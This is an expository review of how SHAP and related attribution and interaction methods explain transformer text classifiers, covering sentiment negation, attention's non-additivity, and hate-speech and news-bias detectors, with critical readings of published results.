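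The preference for certain positions persisted when the models had something to learn. In a follow-up, Kamp and colleagues trained the same two models to recognise statements about cause and effect, and both did so almost perfectly. Each test text had three sentences, all causal or all non-causal, and appeared in all six possible orders, so an unbiased method would place its top word equally often in the first, second and third sentence. On BERT, the top words skewed towards the last sentence, especially in texts without causal statements. For ModernBERT on causal texts, the positions of SHAP's top words deviated from an even spread by 0.11 and those of LIME's by 0.01.

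## Film reviews: words that carry sentiment and words that reverse it

Film reviews naturally contain cue words. Readers know that "wonderful" counts for a film and "boring" against it, so they can quickly judge whether the word scores make sense. This makes word scores look better on sentiment classification than on almost any other task. But reviews also contain words such as "not" and "never", which can reverse the meaning of nearby words, and a single score per word can't represent that reversal.

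Most tests use two datasets. SST-2, from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, contains short sentences from film reviews, each labelled positive or negative. IMDb contains 50,000 full reviews with the same two labels and an average length of 231 tokens.

### Finding the sentiment words

In *Cross-Domain Faithfulness Evaluation of SHAP and Attention-Based Explanations in Transformer NLP Models*, Firmawan and Darnoto (2026) fine-tuned BERT, RoBERTa, DistilBERT and the newer DeBERTa on IMDb. They ranked the tokens of 200 test reviews by SHAP score, replaced the top one, three or five with mask tokens, and measured how much the predicted probability changed. They repeated the test, ranking the tokens by attention weight instead. The table gives the average change in percentage points.

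| Model | SHAP, top token | SHAP, top five | Attention, top token | Attention, top five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 18.4 | 42.7 | 11.3 | 28.4 |
| RoBERTa | 21.3 | 47.1 | 13.2 | 31.7 |
| DistilBERT | 16.9 | 38.5 | 10.8 | 26.1 |
| DeBERTa | 22.8 | 49.3 | 14.1 | 33.2 |

Five tokens are about 2% of an average review, so SHAP clearly found words that mattered to these models. Some of the five may have come from a single group that SHAP did not split, since the setup lists no limit on model calls above SHAP's default.

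Attention weights do worse because they don't measure a token's full contribution to the prediction. In each layer, the model computes a list of numbers for every token, called its value vector, multiplies it by the token's attention weight, and adds up the results. The weight shows how much of the vector enters the sum but not what the vector contains, including whether it favours "positive" or "negative", so a full stop can get a large weight and change almost nothing. The weights are also never negative and sum to 1, whatever the prediction is.

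*Applied Explainability for Large Language Models* (Kancharla, 2026) compares Integrated Gradients, Kernel SHAP and attention rollout, which combines attention weights across layers, on a DistilBERT model fine-tuned on SST-2. Integrated Gradients consistently highlighted words such as "wonderful" and "engaging". SHAP also found sentiment words, but its token-level scores looked noisy and changed from run to run.

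Kancharla judged the methods mainly by looking at plots, and the paper's "Quantitative Observations" section contains no numbers. The noise may also come from the setup. Kernel SHAP draws random subsets of features and normally replaces each hidden feature with a value from background data. If the features are token positions, it replaces a hidden word with whatever word a background text has in the same position. Kancharla found that the scores changed with the choice of background data.

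A larger test contradicts the preference for Integrated Gradients. Leemann, Fastowski and colleagues (2024), in *Attention Mechanisms Don't Learn Additive Models*, deleted top-ranked tokens from IMDb reviews and averaged the fall in the model's score. On a two-layer BERT, SHAP reached 0.88 and Integrated Gradients 0.08. Deletion tests favour methods that hide words, as SHAP does, but that alone is unlikely to explain such a large gap. The team also gave SHAP 5,000 samples per text, ten times the default limit of the Partition explainer.

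### Swapping words for synonyms

If a classifier treats "film" and "movie" alike, replacing one with the other should barely change the explanation. In *Empirical Characterization of Rationale Stability Under Controlled Perturbations for Explainable Pattern Recognition*, Sakib, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this on BERT, RoBERTa and DistilBERT, using SST-2 and IMDb. They swapped words for synonyms from the lexical database WordNet with a probability of 20%.

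Their stability score is the average cosine similarity between the SHAP scores of texts with the same label. Cosine similarity is 1 when two lists of scores are proportional and 0 when they are orthogonal. The average dropped in all twelve comparisons across models, datasets and splits. On SST-2 test sentences, it fell from 0.110 to 0.095 for BERT and from 0.200 to 0.179 for RoBERTa. A significance test on 200 samples for BERT gave p = 0.021.

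However, the score compares different sentences with the same label, once before the synonym swaps and once after, rather than comparing each sentence with its own paraphrase. If it matches SHAP values by word position, as the description suggests, it can rate two good explanations as inconsistent. "A great film" and "This film is great" would get a similarity of 0 even if SHAP gave all the credit to "great" in both. This may be why the scores are so low even without synonyms.

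The explainer was also limited to 100 model calls per text. The paper mentions Kernel SHAP in one place and SHAP's text explainer in another, but 100 calls are too few for either to explain an IMDb review in much detail. Kernel SHAP would have to estimate about 231 scores from 100 outputs. The Partition explainer, if it split the text evenly, would stop at between eight and sixteen groups of words.

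The deletion results are also puzzling. When Sakib and colleagues masked the top five tokens, RoBERTa's probability on IMDb test reviews fell by only 0.2 points, whereas Firmawan and Darnoto measured a change of 47 points with the same base model and dataset. Sakib and colleagues define their measure as a drop in probability in one place and as a correlation in another, so the two figures may not be comparable. If they are, the highest SHAP scores in the synonym study did not fall on the words that mattered, and their stability is of little interest. A more direct test would compare each sentence's SHAP map with that of its paraphrase, using enough model calls to score every token separately.

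### "Not good" as a game for two words

A single score can be hard to interpret even in a plainly positive sentence. *Explaining Sentiment Analysis*, a tutorial for the shapiq library, which computes Shapley values and interactions, uses a DistilBERT fine-tuned on IMDb to score "I really loved this amazing film". The full sentence scores 0.472 higher than the fully masked one. Of that difference, "amazing" receives 0.156, "loved" 0.147 and "really" 0.137, while the other three words share 0.032.

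"Really" gets almost as much credit as "loved", although it would fit just as well in "really terrible". The model may treat "really" as a mildly positive word, or "really" may mostly strengthen "loved". The score of 0.137 is compatible with both.

Negation makes the problem worse. Suppose a classifier gives these log-odds of "positive" for the text "not good". The numbers are invented but follow the expected pattern.

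| Visible words | Log-odds of "positive" |
|---|---|
| none | 0 |
| "good" | 3.0 |
| "not" | −1.0 |
| "not good" | −2.5 |

If "good" joins first, it adds 3.0. If it joins after "not", it changes the output from −1.0 to −2.5, an effect of −1.5. Its Shapley value is the average of these two effects, 0.75. "Not" has an effect of −1.0 when it joins first and −5.5 when it joins second, so its value is −3.25. The two values sum to −2.5, which matches the output with both words present.

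A map would therefore show "good" in pale red, as weakly positive, although it has that effect in neither context. It is strongly positive alone and negative after "not", and its score of 0.75 is the midpoint of the two effects. The missing information is the pairwise interaction, −2.5 − 3.0 + 1.0 + 0 = −4.5, which SHAP splits equally between the two words' scores: 3.0 − 2.25 for "good" and −1.0 − 2.25 for "not".

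A word can change the output a great deal and still have a Shapley value of zero, because opposite effects can cancel in the average. If the output for "not good" were −4.0 instead of −2.5, "good" would have an effect of −3.0 after "not", and its Shapley value would be 0.

In a reversal, the sign of a word's effect depends on its neighbour, whereas under the either/or and both-required rules for planted triggers, the words push in the same direction.

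### Scores for pairs and groups

Shapley interaction methods score pairs or larger groups of words as well as single words. The shapiq tutorial uses the k-SII index, which adjusts Shapley interaction index scores so that they again sum to the prediction. When it reports single words and pairs, it subtracts half of each pair score from both words in the pair. For the invented "not good" example, this gives 3.0 to "good", −1.0 to "not" and −4.5 to the pair, so a reader can see each word's effect alone and the reversal when they are combined.

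The tutorial estimates its pair scores with the method from *KernelSHAP-IQ* (2024), which extends Kernel SHAP's weighted regression to interactions. *SHAP-IQ* (2023) goes beyond pairs and estimates interactions among up to four words in IMDb sentences such as "It is a gruesome cannibal movie. But it's not bad." An explanation with more terms describes the model more accurately but takes longer to read. *shapiq* (2024), the paper on the library, examines this trade-off across 100 benchmark games.

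Interactions, like single scores, depend on how words are hidden. The tutorial replaces hidden words with mask tokens, whereas *SVARM-IQ* (2024) deletes them, so the two can give different values for "good" alone and different interactions.

*Faith-Shap* applies its own interaction index to a complaint by someone who rented a film and got a headache instead. The classifier gives the text a 2.6% chance of being positive. "Instead" scores −0.321 and "headache" −0.205, but the pair scores +0.252. The pair score is positive because either word alone already makes the review look negative, and adding their scores would count the same evidence twice. The three numbers sum to −0.274, which is smaller in magnitude than the score for "instead" alone.

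The choice of index also affects whether single words or pairs lead the list. For this review, the leading entries in *Faith-Shap*'s index are eight single words and one pair. Those in the Shapley-Taylor index, which divides the same credit differently, are all pairs, including "view" with "instead" (−0.178) and "headache" with "Texas" (−0.139). A list full of pairs is therefore not enough to conclude that the model relies mainly on combinations.

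### The cost of searching a whole review

A 20-word sentence has 190 pairs of words. An average IMDb review of 231 tokens has 26,565 pairs and about two million groups of three. Methods that go through every combination become impractical at around 20 words.

Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025), in *SPEX*, extended the search for interactions between words to inputs of about 1,000 words. In their running example, "Her acting never fails to impress", methods that score single words give positive credit to both "never" and "fails", while SPEX reports "never fails" as a pair. Masking "never" turns the prediction negative.

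SPEX writes the model's output for any set S of visible words as a sum of terms, one for each possible group T:

f(S) = Σ over all T of (−1)^|S∩T| F(T)

This is a Fourier transform for masks. F(T) measures how much the output depends on the group T as a whole. For the invented "not good", the term for the pair is −1.125, a quarter of the interaction of −4.5. A long review has an enormous number of terms, but SPEX relies on the assumption that nearly all of them are close to zero. It uses an error-correcting code, the kind that recovers messages from a noisy channel, to choose the masks and decode which groups have large terms.

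The search still takes many model calls. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) reports that SPEX needs about 20,000 for a 100-word text and introduces a method that needs roughly a tenth as many. The method runs the model on randomly masked inputs, trains a set of small decision trees to predict the outputs, and extracts the important groups from the trees. This works because a large group rarely matters unless smaller groups within it matter too. In tests on 20 samples from a sentiment task and an image-captioning task, for the most important groups, usually over 80% of the groups formed by dropping one member were also important.

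On IMDb reviews of 256 to 512 words, about 200 terms described the behaviour of a DistilBERT classifier almost as well as the full set of trees. That is very few compared with all possible groups, but still too many for a readable explanation of a film review.

Kang and colleagues tested SPEX on 160 film reviews, from 8 words to about 2,000, and measured how well each explanation predicted the model's output on 10,000 new random masks. SPEX did better than methods that score single words, and on short reviews it did about as well as methods that check every combination. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that SPEX can fail when many groups matter at once, and that reading the interactions by hand is slow. *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (2026) raises a related problem with their question-answering test, which compared the groups SPEX found with passages that people had marked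 as relevant. People had marked a flat list, so agreement with it shows little about whether they can understand combinations.

### Why attention does not add up

Negation is a feature of language, but Leemann and colleagues argue that transformers have a more basic problem with single scores for words. A model is additive if its output is a constant plus the sum of a fixed weight for each word, which may depend on the word's position. They prove that a simple transformer can't be additive unless its output is constant or depends only on the first token.

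The proof uses a text that repeats one word, such as "perfect". An attention layer gives each token a weight, and the weights sum to 1 over the whole text, so each of k copies gets a weight of 1/k. All copies have the same value vector v, so the layer's output is k × (1/k) × v = v, whether the text contains one "perfect" or ten. In an additive model, each additional "perfect" would raise the output by the same amount. More layers don't help, because identical inputs at every position produce identical outputs, which the next layer then takes as its inputs.

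A real four-layer BERT behaved much like this. Its log-odds of "positive" were 2.5 for both "perfect" and "perfect perfect", −2.6 for "worst", and −2.5 for "worst worst". An additive model with these outputs must give a second "perfect" a weight of 0, so it predicts −2.6 for "worst perfect". BERT's output was 0.0, about midway between its outputs for the two words alone.

To test whether training could overcome this, the team generated texts from ten words with fixed weights, such as 1.5 for "perfect" and −1.0 for "bad", and drew the labels from the resulting log-odds. Ordinary fully connected networks learned the rule reasonably well. Transformers gave almost the same output however often "perfect" appeared, and adding layers made no difference. For these transformers, the SHAP score for each "perfect" was above its true weight of 1.5 in short texts and below it in long ones. The scores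 may have described the transformers correctly, but they did not recover the weights used to generate the labels.

The theorem leaves out position information and treats the start token like any other, but a real BERT could use both to tell one copy from ten. Leemann and colleagues answer that a network of realistic size couldn't undo the averaging for every possible text, though this argument about capacity isn't part of the proof. The proof also compares texts of different lengths, whereas SHAP normally keeps the length fixed by inserting mask tokens. At a fixed length, an attention layer can be additive, because if it gives all n tokens equal weight, each contributes 1/n of its value.

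### Two scores per word

The team's alternative, SLALOM, gives each token two numbers. Its value v is the log-odds the model would give to the token alone, and its importance s determines how much weight the token gets next to others. The predicted log-odds for a text are a weighted average of the values:

F = Σ αᵢ vᵢ, where αᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ)

With equal importances and values of 2.5 for "perfect" and −2.6 for "worst", SLALOM predicts −0.05 for "worst perfect", close to BERT's 0.0.

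Suppose such a model reads a text with one cue word of value 4 and importance 3, and nine filler words of value 0 and importance 0. An empty text scores 0, and the full text scores 4e³ / (e³ + 9), or about 2.76. If SHAP hides words by deleting them, the cue adds 4.00 when it comes first, 3.81 when one filler is already there, and so on down to 2.76 when all nine are. The cue's SHAP value is the average of these, 3.31. Because the SHAP values must sum to 2.76, each filler gets about −0.06.

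The cue's score is higher than the whole prediction, and the nine neutral words get slightly negative scores because each one takes some weight away from the cue. A reader would probably mistake pale blue on "the" or "film" for weak criticism. The effect grows with the length of the text. With 99 fillers, the full text scores 0.67, the cue gets 1.45, and the fillers together get −0.78.

These negative scores disappear if SHAP uses a mask token that behaves like a filler. The cue then shares attention with nine other tokens whether or not they are masked, so it gets 2.76 and the fillers get 0. The amount of attention a model gives to mask tokens can therefore affect whether neutral words in a real review receive small negative scores.

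On real IMDb and Yelp reviews, Leemann and colleagues removed up to ten random tokens and used each explanation to predict the change in output. The more accurate of two versions of SLALOM had up to 70% less squared error than the closest competitor. In the deletion test, which measures how well an explanation ranks words, SHAP did about as well as this version of SLALOM on IMDb, averaging 0.868 over three models compared with 0.866, and clearly better on Yelp. SHAP took 11.6 seconds per text, compared with 3.8 for this version of SLALOM.

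The separate values can also expose weaknesses. In a BERT film-review classifier, "somehow", "maybe", "however" and "surprised" had strongly negative values and high importance. Adding a few such words changed a prediction from positive to negative, though the review's meaning stayed essentially the same.

But SLALOM can't represent the reversal in "not good". A weighted average always lies between the highest and lowest values, so words with values of 3.0 and −1.0 can't produce −2.5. SLALOM has the same problem with "never fails" if both words are negative alone and positive together. Leemann and colleagues acknowledge that their scores don't cover the meaning of phrases. SLALOM corrects for how words compete for attention, but capturing negation still requires scores for pairs of words.

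### What SHAP claims about a prediction

The theorem about transformers doesn't make any SHAP score wrong, because SHAP doesn't assume that the model is additive. Shapley's proof sets no conditions on how the players interact. *Integrating Attention into Explanation Frameworks for Language and Vision Transformers* (Eggen, Lysnæs-Larsen and Strümke, 2025) describes SHAP values as explaining the shift from a base value to the prediction for one input. In the SLALOM example they explain that shift exactly, since 3.31 minus nine times 0.061 is 2.76.

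The reply is correct, but it means that readers can conclude less from the scores than most assume. As Eggen and colleagues note, SHAP also approximates the model with a simpler one, which is a sum. The sum is guaranteed to match the classifier for only two inputs, the full text and the fully masked text. For "good" alone, the sum predicts 0.75, while the invented classifier gives 3.0. In the SLALOM example, deleting the cue lowers the output by 2.76, while the sum predicts 3.31. Deleting one filler raises the output by 0.10, while the sum predicts 0.06.

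These errors can be large over many masks. Butler and colleagues cite the SPEX experiments as showing that SHAP scores can predict a model's output on random masks less accurately than a constant guess. SHAP still does well in deletion tests, which use only its ranking of the words. A SHAP map of a film review can therefore rank "wonderful" and "boring" highest and still poorly predict the model's output when several words are missing.

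An analyst who suspects that "not" reverses "good" can check with three more model calls: one with "not" hidden, one with "good" hidden and one with both hidden. Together with the original output, these give the interaction between the two words when the rest of the review is visible.

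## Toxic comments and slanted news: when one loaded word decides

An insult in an online comment, like "boring" in a film review, is a cue word that readers recognise, so a SHAP map that marks it in red is easy to follow. But loaded words also appear in harmless text, because people quote insults, report crimes and name the groups they belong to. A classifier that reacts to the word alone will flag those texts too. These errors are false alarms, while harmful texts that the classifier fails to flag are misses.

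### Insults in news comments

In *Beyond Accuracy*, Trishita Dhara and Siddhesh Sheth fine-tuned RoBERTa-base on 20,000 texts from Civil Comments, a collection of reader comments from about 50 news websites, and tested it on 4,000 more. Each comment has a toxicity score between 0 and 1, and they labeled comments scoring 0.5 or more as toxic.

| | Flagged as toxic | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments | 196 | 120 |
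| Harmless comments | 118 | 3,566 |

The classifier's accuracy was 0.94, but a program that always answered "not toxic" would reach 0.92, because only 316 of the 4,000 comments were toxic. The classifier missed 38% of the toxic comments, and 38% of the comments it flagged were not toxic.

In correctly flagged comments, SHAP gave high scores to open insults and emotionally charged words. The paper's example of a correct flag begins "What a more on. Do your damn job!", and its example of a false alarm is a sarcastic remark about "Lady" Hillary looking down on the "deplorable masses". According to the paper, SHAP sometimes traced such errors to a single swear word or political term that was not abusive in context. Some of these errors may be borderline, since a comment with a toxicity score of 0.49 counts as harmless.

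The missed comments were mostly indirect, rhetorical or dependent on context. A summary table in the paper links misses to weak and diffuse attribution but doesn't name the attribution method. The method is probably Integrated Gradients, because according to one row it captures long-range connections better than SHAP. In another row, the scores in correctly flagged comments are spread across many tokens, which contradicts what the paper reports about SHAP. The paper includes no SHAP map of a missed comment.

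Weak scores on missed comments would be unsurprising in any case, because the scores in a comment add up to only the difference between the prediction and the baseline. If the fully masked text has a toxicity probability of 0.05, the scores add up to 0.15 in a missed comment with a probability of 0.20, compared with 0.85 in a flagged comment with a probability of 0.90. The missed comment's map will be pale unless large positive and negative scores cancel out. One word could still account for most of the 0.15, so a pale map doesn't necessarily mean that credit is spread across many words.

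Dhara and Sheth conclude that Integrated Gradients spreads credit more widely than SHAP, which makes it more sensitive to context but harder to read. Their example for Integrated Gradients is a comment that the model rated harmless with a probability of 0.997. The top tokens are "away" (0.221), "war" (0.195) and "to" (0.165), and the eight scores listed have an effective number of 6.9 out of a possible 8. But their SHAP maps show comments that the model flagged as toxic. Harmless comments rarely contain a word that proves them harmless, so the wide spread may come from the text rather than the method.

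A fair comparison would use the same comments for both methods. Dhara and Sheth also chose their examples by hand, favouring predictions the model was confident about, and did not test whether deleting the highlighted words changed the output.

### Hostility without a cue word

Earlier research had already distinguished open hostility from implied hostility. Implicit hate expresses contempt for a group through stereotypes, sarcasm or allusion, without slurs. *Chain of Explanation* (2022) assumes that SHAP and LIME give reliable information when a text contains obviously discriminatory words. For implicit hate, it uses explanations written as sentences. The assumption is plausible, but the paper presents it in the introduction as background to its new method.

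Human annotators also need more words to point out implicit hate. For *ParsHate* (2026), a dataset of Persian tweets, they marked the passages that made each tweet hateful. The passages marked for implicit hate were longer and more often whole clauses. They also contained more names, such as those of politicians and historical figures (43%, compared with 13% for explicit hate).

Almost half of the implicit tweets (48%) relied on a cultural or historical reference. Annotators agreed least about these, with a kappa of 0.43 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). If a classifier did recognise such a reference, a faithful explanation would have to spread the credit over a clause, so the Partition explainer's tendency to leave groups of words unsplit would do little harm.

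No published study seems to have measured separately how concentrated SHAP maps are for explicit and for implicit hate. The closest work, an audit of commercial moderation services, ran SHAP on the errors from one dataset of each kind.

### Five moderation services

*Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) tested five services that websites use to screen text automatically, sending them more than five million queries in 2024. The services were Perspective, from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw, and one each from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Two of the four datasets allow a comparison between explicit and implicit hate. The hate is mostly explicit in HateXplain, which consists of short posts, and mostly implicit in ToxiGen, which consists largely of machine-generated statements.

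| Service | Misses, implicit (ToxiGen) | Misses, explicit (HateXplain) | False alarms, ToxiGen | False alarms, HateXplain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 51.9% | 20.0% | 7.2% | 44.2% |
| Google | 35.5% | 4.0% | 39.1% | 76.8% |
| Microsoft | 63.9% | 10.3% | 16.4% | 61.2% |
| OpenAI | 33.2% | 8.9% | 5.6% | 41.1% |
| Perspective | 75.4% | 20.6% | 1.2% | 42.3% |

Every service missed far more hate when the hate was implicit, and all of them raised far more false alarms on HateXplain. One would expect both results from classifiers that rely on loaded words. But the datasets differ in other ways, including who or what wrote the texts, so the gaps do not measure the effect of explicit wording alone.

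Running SHAP on a paid service is slow, so Hartmann and colleagues explained only the errors on these two datasets. Even that took more than a million queries, and the analyses of Perspective and Microsoft ran continuously for two weeks. They then averaged each word's scores over all errors of the same kind, grouping close variants such as "woman" and "women".

In OpenAI's false alarms on ToxiGen, the words that contributed most were "gay", "kill", "chinese", "muslim" and "christians". For Google, 26 of the top 50 words named a group. In the misses on ToxiGen, friendly words pushed the score towards "harmless". "Lucky" was among the top five for Google, OpenAI and Perspective, and "brave" was among the top five for Amazon. On HateXplain, the top words in missed posts had little in common and included "penguin", "door" and "season".

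So the map of a missed text can contain strong words, if positive words outweigh the hostile meaning. The averages don't show clearly how often this happens, because a word that occurs in only a few texts can top the list. Two of the researchers therefore read a sample of 928 false alarms and 1,086 misses and sorted them by cause. Positive words explained only 4 to 9% of the misses, depending on the service, while implicit hate explained 19 to 28%. Neutral sentences that mentioned a group made up 15 to 27% of the false alarms for four of the services and 6% for Perspective.

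The researchers used the maps to assign the causes, so these counts don't independently confirm the SHAP scores. If a group's name was the only highlighted word in a neutral sentence, they attributed the false alarm to that name. They also judged 2 to 13% of the false alarms to be hateful, disagreeing with the original labels.

The choice of filler is another weakness. Hartmann and colleagues replaced hidden words with BERT's mask token, but only Amazon disclosed that its service uses models based on BERT. A model not based on BERT may process the token as an odd string of ordinary text, which would then affect the scores.

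A separate experiment avoids both problems. The team replaced words for marginalised groups with words for the corresponding dominant group, left the rest of each sentence unchanged, and compared the services' scores. They used 34 pairs of words in about 25,700 template sentences and 9,200 sentences adapted from HateXplain. Terms for LGBTQIA+ people raised the hate score in every service, and "gay" raised it by 0.24 on average. This supports the SHAP result for "gay" without hiding any words.

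The two kinds of evidence agreed less well for Google. Its service raised many false alarms on texts about Muslims, but swapping the group's name had no large effect. Hartmann and colleagues suggest that related words such as "Islam" may have caused the false alarms, but they leave the question open.

Classifiers can easily learn such reactions from their training data. In HateXplain, 85% of the sentences containing a neutral word for a marginalised group were labelled "hate speech". A model trained on such data would usually be right if it treated the group's name as a cue for hate speech.

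### Loaded words in the news

In news reports, a loaded word may come from the reporter or from the person quoted. Ghosh compared two classifiers on BABE, a dataset of news sentences that experts labelled as biased or neutral. He had built one of them, Bias-Detector, with two colleagues. The other, here called DA-RoBERTa, is a RoBERTa model with extra pretraining for the news domain before fine-tuning on BABE.

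Bias-Detector had the higher accuracy (0.852, compared with 0.823), but DA-RoBERTa was right more often when it flagged a sentence as biased (0.970, compared with 0.924). The published scores imply a test set of 1,000 sentences, 441 of them neutral. Bias-Detector wrongly flagged 37 of the neutral sentences (8.4%), and DA-RoBERTa wrongly flagged 12 (2.7%). But DA-RoBERTa missed 165 biased sentences, compared with 111 for Bias-Detector.

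Ghosh reports false-alarm rates of 15.6% for Bias-Detector and 5.7% for DA-RoBERTa, and says that DA-RoBERTa produces 63% fewer false alarms. These rates use the wrong denominators. He explained every false alarm but at most 100 correct flags and 100 correctly passed sentences per model, then divided the false alarms by the number of sentences explained (37 of 237 and 12 of 212). The rates therefore depend on how many correct predictions he chose to explain. DA-RoBERTa's 12 false alarms are 68% fewer than Bias-Detector's 37.

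He also cites McNemar's test, which compares two classifiers on the same texts, as support for the difference in false alarms (p = 0.017). But he applied the test to all errors, and Bias-Detector made fewer of those than DA-RoBERTa, 148 to 177. The difference in false alarms is still convincing, because the same test on the counts of 37 and 12 gives a p-value below 0.001 no matter how many sentences both models wrongly flagged.

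Ghosh ranked the words by their average absolute SHAP scores. Bias-Detector's top words include "boasted", "bloated", "dubious", "antisemitic" and "skeptics". DA-RoBERTa's list also includes "dubious" and "antisemitic", along with "heartlessness", "flippantly" and "lashed". Most of these words express a judgement, as one would hope from a detector of slanted writing. But it is hard to tell from the lists which model raises many false alarms and which raises few.

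Ghosh found that Bias-Detector's SHAP scores were larger on false alarms than on correct flags, averaging 0.0354 per word in absolute value on the false alarms. DA-RoBERTa's scores were larger on correct flags and averaged 0.0215 on false alarms. DA-RoBERTa was also less confident in its false alarms, giving "biased" an average probability of 0.673, compared with 0.796 for Bias-Detector.

He concludes that strong but misleading word cues drive Bias-Detector's false alarms. The evidence for "illegal" fits this conclusion. Its average score was 0.349 in correct flags and 0.140 in false alarms, so it pushed towards "biased" in both. However, the next three words on the false-alarm list, "said" (−0.130), "tuesday" (−0.113) and "could" (−0.109), pushed the other way. An average of absolute scores counts such words as if they supported the flag.

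In a 30-word sentence, an average of 0.0354 adds up to 1.06. The prediction minus the baseline can't exceed 0.796 for a typical false alarm, so some positive and negative scores must cancel out. The large average may therefore mean that these sentences contain strong evidence on both sides. Summing the positive and negative scores separately would show which explanation is right.

Ghosh finds it puzzling that the model confidently labelled the text biased when many of the top words counted against that label, and suggests that interactions or context SHAP can't capture may be the reason. Interactions may well be present, but SHAP includes them in the word scores. A simpler possibility is that many smaller positive scores add up to outweigh a few large negative ones, and the baseline may already lean towards "biased".

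The models also seemed to make different kinds of errors. Ghosh sorted the 100 highest-scoring words by type and found that judgemental language dominated Bias-Detector's list for both correct flags and false alarms. It also dominated DA-RoBERTa's correct flags, but function words such as "the" and "of" and expressions of time played a larger part in its false alarms. He attributes these false alarms to ambiguity in how a sentence frames or reports a claim, rather than to one loaded word. Their top word was "claims" (0.206), which can either cast doubt on a statement or just report it.

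This explanation is plausible, but the list is weak evidence for it. DA-RoBERTa made only 12 false alarms, and 12 news sentences contain a few hundred different words at most, so a list of the top 100 would include many ordinary words whatever caused the errors. Function words can also receive some of a stronger word's credit when the two are in the same unsplit group. Reading the 12 sentences would be more informative than counting their words.

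### A bad reason or a bad map?

When SHAP marks "gay" or "illegal" in deep red in a harmless sentence, either the classifier really relies on the word, which is a bad basis for its decision, or the SHAP map is wrong. Putting the word into new, harmless sentences and checking whether the classifier flags them shows which is true.

In *Necessity and Sufficiency for Explaining Text Classifiers*, Balkır, Nejadgholi and colleagues (2022) used HateCheck, a set of short test sentences built from handwritten templates. They trained six BERT classifiers on three datasets, using the label "hate" or the broader label "abuse". They computed SHAP scores for the word "Muslims" in openly hateful sentences that the classifiers had flagged correctly. Then they counted how often the classifiers flagged neutral or positive sentences about Muslims, such as "I live with two Muslims."

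| Training data and label | SHAP for "Muslims" | Necessity | Sufficiency | Harmless sentences flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Founta, hate | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.81 | 78% |
| Founta, abuse | 0.39 | 0.65 | 0.82 | 78% |
| Davidson, hate | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.74 | 78% |
| Davidson, abuse | 0.37 | 0.83 | 0.41 | 22% |
| Vidgen, hate | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.88 | 82% |
| Vidgen, abuse | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.88 | 96% |

In four of the classifiers, SHAP gave the word "Muslims" a score of 0.75 or more, and all four flagged at least 78% of the harmless sentences. The SHAP maps correctly showed that these classifiers relied on the word, which is a bad reason to flag a sentence. LIME did much worse. Its average score for the word was close to zero in all six classifiers, and slightly negative in one that flagged 78% of the harmless sentences.

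Moderate SHAP scores were less informative. The word's score was 0.39 for the Founta abuse classifier and 0.37 for the Davidson abuse classifier, but Founta flagged 78% of the harmless sentences and Davidson flagged 22%. These SHAP scores had standard deviations of 0.2 or more, so they don't indicate such a large difference in flagging rates.

Balkır and colleagues use the sentence "I hate women" to illustrate the problem. A good classifier should need both "hate" and "women" to detect hate speech, because "I hate oranges" is harmless and so is a sentence that merely mentions women. A biased classifier might flag any sentence that contains either word. In the tests with planted triggers, SHAP divided the credit equally whether the rule required both words or just one. This matters more in moderation than it did in those tests, because it can hide the difference between a sound classifier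 and one that flags people for naming their own group.

Their solution is to give each word two scores. Necessity measures how much the prediction changes when the word is replaced along with random sets of other words, and sufficiency measures how well the label holds when the word is kept and others change. In "I hate women", a good classifier should give "women" high necessity but low sufficiency. The two abuse classifiers with similar SHAP scores had sufficiencies of 0.82 and 0.41, which matches their behaviour on harmless sentences.

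Part of the improvement may come from the replacement text. Balkır and colleagues used a language model to fill the gaps with one to seven tokens instead of masking words, and they fine-tuned it on harmless text so that it would not add new insults. The comparison with SHAP therefore changes both the kind of score and the filler. It also covers only six classifiers and two groups, although the results for "women" were similar. Classifiers with SHAP scores of 0.36 and 0.42 for that word had false-alarm rates of 2% and 31%.

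In *Bridging Fairness and Explainability*, Wang, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025) ran a larger test on BERT, RoBERTa and several larger language models, using Civil Comments and a related dataset. For each comment, they compared the strongest attribution on a word for a group with the change in the prediction when they replaced that group with another. Among 16 variants of attribution methods, leave-one-out and several methods based on gradient size tracked the change best, and Kernel SHAP was not among the top methods.

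Leave-one-out has an advantage here because, like the swap, it changes one word and keeps the rest. Kernel SHAP may also have made too few model calls. On BERT it took 0.14 seconds per comment, compared with 0.33 for leave-one-out, which needs about one call per token. Kernel SHAP therefore probably made fewer calls than the comment had tokens, which is too few to estimate a separate score for each token. The result is therefore weak evidence about how SHAP performs with enough calls.

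Swapping one group for another can also miss bias. In RoBERTa, replacing one racial group with another changed the predicted probability by only 2.6 percentage points on average, and the changes for gender and religion were even smaller. But a classifier that reacts equally strongly to "Christian", "Muslim" and "Jewish" would pass this test and still flag harmless comments about all three. Neutral test sentences like those in HateCheck would reveal this bias.

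Wang and colleagues also found that explanations are a poor way to choose the fairest of several models. Ranking the models by their average attribution on group words was less reliable than swapping the groups in a sample of comments and measuring how the predictions changed. Swapping often takes less computation too. Attribution is more useful within one model, where it can help identify individual predictions to check by swapping.

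There is also some direct evidence that SHAP maps of offensive text are faithful. Attanasio, Nozza and colleagues (2022) compared four attribution methods on classifiers that detect misogyny in English and Italian, and found that only two were faithful and in line with human expectations. Those two were SHAP and a method called Sampling and Occlusion, according to *Exploring the Plausibility of Hate and Counter Speech Detectors with Explainable AI* (Böck, Slijepčević and Zeppelzauer, 2024).

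Agreement with human expectations doesn't by itself make an explanation trustworthy, because developers can train for it. In *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection*, Eilertsen, Bjørgfinsdóttir and colleagues (2025) trained a BERT classifier to attend to the words that annotators had marked in HateXplain. The overlap with the human markings rose from 0.13 to 0.54 on a scale from 0 to 1. But deleting the highlighted words lowered the prediction by 0.42, slightly less than the 0.45 for plain BERT's attention. The classifier was also hardly better at telling harmless posts that mention a group from toxic posts that don't, scoring 0.72 compared with 0.71 for plain BERT.

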